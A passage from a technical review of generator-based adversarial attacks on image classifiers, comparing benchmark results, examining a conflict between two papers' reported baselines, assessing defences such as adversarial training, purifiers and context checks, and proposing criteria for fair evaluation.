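DSVA trains its generator on the features of two transformers that were trained on unlabelled images. GE-AdvGAN modifies the gradients that train AdvGAN's generator, and ADA aims to disrupt the surrogate's attention in varied ways. Among the per-image attacks, OPS computes gradients over many random transformations and small perturbations, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate first, and BFA aims to suppress features that only the surrogate uses. The benchmark also lists DiffAttack (48.2%) and FAP (42.8%) with the generators, but DiffAttack searches separately for each image, and FAP appears to do the same.

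LTP, from 2021, has a higher average than GE-AdvGAN from 2024 and DSVA from 2025, although DSVA slightly outperforms LTP on ViT (56.3% against 53.5%). Wang and colleagues also found that several newer gradient attacks did worse than one from 2021, and took this as a sign that earlier comparisons had been unfair.

LTP's lead over CDA comes mostly from transformers. On VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, LTP averages 99.0% and CDA 97.8%. On ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, LTP averages 78.9% and CDA 60.8%. Nakka and Alahi had found almost no advantage for a middle-layer loss against transformers, but they used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a smaller budget. Their result therefore seems to depend on the set-up and may not show a general limit of feature objectives.

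These generators were tested on the same pictures, with the same budget and victims, but perhaps not with the same surrogate. ResNet-50 is the default surrogate and is listed with most of the other results, but not with those for the generators. GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of pictures and ResNet-50 on only 68.1%, and ADA shows a similar gap. A generator normally does best against its own surrogate, so these two may have been trained against another network. DSVA uses transformers as surrogates by design.

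### What does a generator gain from its training set?

A per-image attack fits its changes to one picture, while a generator trains on thousands and has to find changes that work on most of them. The benchmark gives a rough estimate of how much training on many images helps. Like LTP, the per-image attack ILA enlarges the difference between clean and altered activations at a chosen layer, but it averaged 38.1% on the seven standard classifiers, compared with LTP's 87.5%. The two methods also differ in other ways, but Nakka and Salzmann saw a similar drop when they used LTP's loss in a per-image attack.

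The strongest per-image attacks can use training data too. DRA fine-tunes its surrogate so that its gradients better reflect how real pictures of each class are distributed. DRA beats LTP by less than one point on the seven standard classifiers, and its large lead in the overall average comes from its results against the defences.

Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks of different kinds because an attacker can combine them, for example by training LTP's generator against DRA's fine-tuned surrogate, a combination the benchmark does not include. The ranking also does not account for computation. Many recent per-image attacks compute gradients over several altered copies of the picture at every step, whereas a trained generator needs one pass and no gradients.

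Every test picture has only one correct label, so an attack counts as successful even if the victim classifier then predicts another object in the picture. The benchmark is good evidence of how well attacks transfer between single-label classifiers, but it cannot show whether an attack hides every object in a scene.

### Targeted generators

The benchmark also tests three generators for targeted attacks. M3D averaged 46.8%, TTP 29.9% and AIM 23.2%. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers and is designed to reduce their disagreement, so that the attack depends less on either one.

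AIM's ranking contradicts the results in its own paper, where it clearly beat TTP. That comparison used only three target classes, and the choice of classes could explain part of the reversal.

L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, was the best per-image attack in the targeted tests. It averaged 56.6%, compared with 14.8% for the Logit attack. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, yet it beat every method designed for targeted ones. Whether generators beat per-image attacks therefore depends heavily on which per-image attack they are compared with.

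### One attack, two very different scores

Papers on generators for images with several objects compare them with GAP, CDA and LTP, retrained on scenes from Pascal VOC or COCO. Two papers report very different results for one such test, in which a GAP generator trained on Pascal VOC against ResNet-152 attacks an ImageNet VGG-16 within a budget of 10. VGG-16's accuracy is 70.2% without an attack. Under attack, it falls only to 69.2% in the LPD-Attack paper (Aich, Li and colleagues), but to 34.0% in the GAMA paper (Aich, Ta and colleagues). The two teams share five members.

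The disagreement extends to the other methods. The table gives average accuracy under attack for the same six ImageNet classifiers, again with Pascal VOC and ResNet-152.

| Attack | LPD-Attack paper | GAMA paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| GAP | 73.1% | 50.1% |
| CDA | 72.3% | 42.2% |
| LTP | 69.9% | 43.6% |
| BIA | – | 36.4% |
| LPD-Attack | 45.1% | – |
| GAMA | – | 22.4% |

In the first column, LPD-Attack is far ahead of the older methods, but in the second, CDA, LTP and BIA are all stronger than LPD-Attack's 45.1%. The figures also conflict, though less sharply, for training on COCO against DenseNet-169. LTP leaves 42.4% accuracy in the LPD-Attack paper and 29.5% in the GAMA paper. LPD-Attack leaves 27.5%, so its lead over LTP is about 15 points by the first figure and 2 by the second.

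The victims cannot explain the gap, because their clean accuracies match almost exactly. The choice of layer cannot explain it for GAP, whose loss uses only the final scores, and both teams replaced that loss with binary cross-entropy. The supplements describe the training:

| Setting | LPD-Attack paper | GAMA paper |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 | 16 |
| Passes through Pascal VOC | 20 | 10 |
| Passes through COCO | 20 | 5 |
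| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.0001 | Adam, 0.0001 |
| Clamping to 0–1 | Applied to all attacks | Not mentioned |

Shorter training is not the cause either. On Pascal VOC, doubling both the batch size and the number of passes leaves the number of weight updates unchanged. On COCO, the older methods did worse in the LPD-Attack paper than in the GAMA paper, even though the generators received twice as many updates.

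The two papers also disagree on multi-label victims, but in the opposite direction. With the same GAP set-up, the multi-label ResNet-152 scored 58.8% in the LPD-Attack paper and 72.3% in the GAMA paper, so GAP appears stronger in the LPD-Attack paper, where it failed on ImageNet. VGG-19 and DenseNet-169 show the same reversal. This suggests that the disagreement isn't simply due to a better-trained GAP generator in one paper, which should do better on both kinds of victim.

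One possible cause is the order of two processing steps. Aich, Li and colleagues normalise each picture before the generator receives it, and they clamp the altered picture to values between 0 and 1. Normalising subtracts the average colour and divides by the standard deviation, which puts many values below 0 or above 1. If the clamp acted on a picture that was still normalised, it would set all original red values below about 124 to 0 and all those above about 182 to 1.

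Such a mistake would damage every image under every attack, which fits the suspiciously similar scores on multi-label victims. It would also block the gradient wherever the clamp acts, which could weaken the generators' training. For this explanation to hold, the ImageNet tests must have run without the faulty clamp, since GAP hardly lowers accuracy there. The explanation is only a guess, because the written descriptions don't give the exact order of the steps. An error in the GAMA experiments could also contribute to the conflict.

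It therefore remains unclear which baseline scores are right. It is also unclear whether LPD-Attack is weaker than LTP or BIA, because whatever lowered the older methods' scores in its paper may have lowered its own scores too. Neither of the two papers that propose attacks for several objects tests the other's method.

### Defences that change the classifier

Adversarial training produces altered pictures while the classifier is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. Randomised smoothing has the classifier label many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer, so an attacker has to change the label on most of the noisy copies.

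The next table gives attack success rates from the 2026 benchmark against all five defences. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to clean the image before it reaches the classifier.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step gradient attack | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 31.3% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
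| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2% | 36.0% | 73.5% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| DSVA | 42.5% | 33.2% | 72.7% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| BFA | 44.6% | 33.0% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

LTP's 41.1% success rate against adversarial training includes every picture that the defended classifier already mislabels without an attack. Wang and colleagues do not report this clean error, but it is probably close to 40%, because even the ten-step attack, which barely transfers to ordinary classifiers, scores 39.7%. The lowest rate for any untargeted attack is ADA's 38.4%, and if the clean error is about 38%, LTP adds errors on only about 3 pictures in 100. With 1,000 pictures, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences between the four generators in this column are weak evidence that any one is better than another.

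The targeted results support this reading, because a classifier that already mislabels a clean picture rarely gives it the attacker's chosen label. Against the adversarially trained classifier, TTP and M3D each succeeded on 0.2% of pictures and AIM on 0.1%. These rates show how little clean error contributes to a targeted score, but they don't prove that untargeted attacks fail, because targeted attacks are harder.

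A test in *Supplementary material for “GAMA”* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) supports the same conclusion. Its accuracy chart for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 includes the result without an attack and is marked only from 44.5% to 45.5%, so none of the five generators seems to have lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. The paper correctly describes GAMA as "slightly better" than the others, but the effect is tiny.

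Smoothing gives similar results. The ten-step attack scores 26.2% and LTP 29.4%, so most of LTP's apparent successes are again probably clean errors. These defences stop the perturbations that the tested generators learned, but they don't stop transfer attacks in general, since DRA reaches 70.8% against adversarial training and 85.7% against smoothing. The defended classifiers also have a high clean error, and a classifier that mislabels two pictures in five without an attack is of limited use.

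### Defences that clean the picture

HGD removes noise with a network trained to make the classifier's high-level features match those of the clean image. It works well against the ten-step attack but does almost nothing against LTP or CDA. It may have learned to remove the fine noise from gradient attacks but not the larger patterns that generators produce.

NRP, the neural representation purifier, also uses a network trained to undo distortions in another network's features. DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well.

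The generators rank differently against the NRP and DiffPure defences. DSVA has the lowest success rate against NRP, at 15.3%, but the highest against DiffPure, at 46.9%. LTP does well against NRP but reaches only 26.0% against DiffPure, where ADA, at 26.3%, is the only other generator with a similarly low rate. An average over five defences is therefore a poor guide to any particular system, and a developer needs the results for the defence in use.

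These attacks are also trained without the defence. An attacker who knew about a purifier could put it in front of the surrogate during training, as long as gradients can pass through it. The success rates against purifiers may therefore understate what an informed attacker could achieve.

Aich, Ta and colleagues tested GAMA against NRP and a much simpler defence, median blur, which replaces each pixel value with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it. If one of the nine values is 130 and the rest are between 118 and 123, the median stays near 120 and the isolated change disappears. A smooth pattern that shifts all nine values by 10 survives because it shifts the median by 10 too.

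The table gives average accuracy under attack for ImageNet versions of VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. The generators were trained against DenseNet-169 with a budget of 10. The undefended averages come from the paper's main tests.

| Training set | Attack | No defence | Median blur | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 73.9% | 69.9% | 62.4% |
| COCO | LTP | 32.7% | 38.0% | 25.4% |
| COCO | BIA | 35.4% | 42.0% | 27.0% |
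| COCO | GAMA | 14.2% | 35.9% | 11.4% |
| Pascal VOC | LTP | 41.9% | 38.8% | 37.7% |
| Pascal VOC | BIA | 39.4% | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| Pascal VOC | GAMA | 28.7% | 37.0% | 26.1% |

(The paper prints 23.7% for BIA with COCO and NRP, but its three results average 27.0%.)

GAMA reduces classifier accuracy the most in every column, as the paper claims, but its advantage largely disappears under median blur. Its lead over LTP with COCO falls from 18.5 points to 2.1, and its lead over BIA with Pascal VOC falls from 10.6 to 1.5. Much of GAMA's advantage over the earlier methods in these tests therefore seems to come from fine detail that a simple filter removes.

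NRP lowers accuracy in every row, both under attack and on clean images, where the drop is 11.5 points. In the 2026 benchmark, it seemed to offer at least some resistance to LTP. The two tests differ in budget, surrogate and victims, and perhaps in the version of the purifier, so it's hard to say why NRP failed here.

### Do the predicted labels belong together?

A classifier that labels several objects in a picture allows a defence that a single-label classifier cannot use. The system can treat a picture as suspicious if the classifier reports two classes that almost never appear together in real scenes, such as a sofa and an aeroplane. The check needs only the predicted labels and a table of which classes occur together.

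This defence comes from earlier work on context consistency, which uses the relationships between objects in a scene to detect attacks. Yin, Li and colleagues describe such checks as robust to the attacks known at the time, but show that carefully designed adversarial examples can evade them. Later attacks on object detectors take context into account from the start. *GLOW* (2024), for example, scores each planned set of false labels for consistency with the scene.

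GAMA's test of the check works as follows:

1. The researchers build a table from the training pictures that marks every pair of classes appearing together in at least one picture.
2. They attack all the test pictures and build a second table from the labels that the classifier predicts.
3. They compute the precision p, the share of pairs in the second table that also appear in the first.
4. They combine p with the misclassification rate m into a "context score", the harmonic mean 2pm / (p + m).

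A high score is meant to show that an attack causes many errors without producing impossible combinations. GAMA had the highest score on both Pascal VOC and COCO, averaged over the surrogates. The test attacked only the surrogates themselves, so it does not measure transfer.

The context score combines precision with the misclassification rate, so it does not measure how often the defence would catch an attack. Suppose one attack has a precision of 0.9 and a misclassification rate of 0.5, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. Their context scores are 0.64 and 0.79, so the second looks harder to detect although it produces more impossible pairs. GAMA causes more errors than the other methods on most of these classifiers, which could give it the highest score even if its label combinations were no more plausible. The results appear only as a bar chart of the combined score, so readers cannot separate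 the effect of more errors from that of more plausible labels.

The tables also ignore how often pairs occur. A pair counts as possible after a single training example, and an impossible pair counts the same whether it appears in one altered picture or a thousand. Common classes such as "person" probably occur with almost everything, so changing "person and bike" to "person and car" would pass. An attack that removes every label, or all but one, leaves no pair to check. This defence may therefore be easy to avoid for an attacker who only wants to hide objects.

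A more useful test would measure how many altered pictures the check flags, how many clean pictures it flags by mistake, and the attack success rate on the altered pictures that pass.

### What would a fair test need?

The conflict over GAP shows that two papers can report the same data, surrogate, budget and victims and still get incompatible results. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore first check that each older method reproduces its published score in its original setting, then train every method with the same code. If GAP hardly lowers accuracy, they should look for an error before using it as a baseline.

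All methods also need to be tested under the same limit on pixel changes, preferably at more than one limit. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them. These files store pixel values as whole numbers, so a change of 0.4 on the scale of 0 to 255 rounds to zero. An attack that relies on such small changes would work in the laboratory but fail on an uploaded picture.

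For single-label classifiers, each attack success rate should be reported with the error on clean images and a result for random noise within the same budget. For images with several objects, the test should count how many of the original objects the classifier still reports and how often it reports none of them, because an average overlap score does not show this.

Repeated training runs are just as important. Aich, Ta and colleagues trained GAMA five times on Pascal VOC against VGG-19, and the ResNet-152 victim's score ranged from 45.5% to 50.9%. They did not repeat training for the older methods. If those vary as much, a lead of two or three points on one victim, from one run of each method, could easily be chance. LPD-Attack's lead of about one point over LTP on multi-label victims was not checked with repeated runs.

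The choice of surrogates also affects the result. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no one can test every possible surrogate and attack. They propose using more than two surrogates, including at least one whose features are similar to the victim's and one whose features are not. They measure similarity with CKA, which Nakka and Salzmann used to compare layers, and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for similar networks and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. They offer no experiment showing that this predicts real risk, but using such a mix would prevent tests in which all the surrogates and victims are closely related.

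The victim models should be current. Most results for GAMA and LPD-Attack come from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers, all designed before 2018. Even for ResNet, Wang and colleagues recommend using newer published weights, because these were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool. A test of attacks on several objects should also include recent multi-label transformers, object detectors and vision-language models, since these are the systems that now describe whole scenes.
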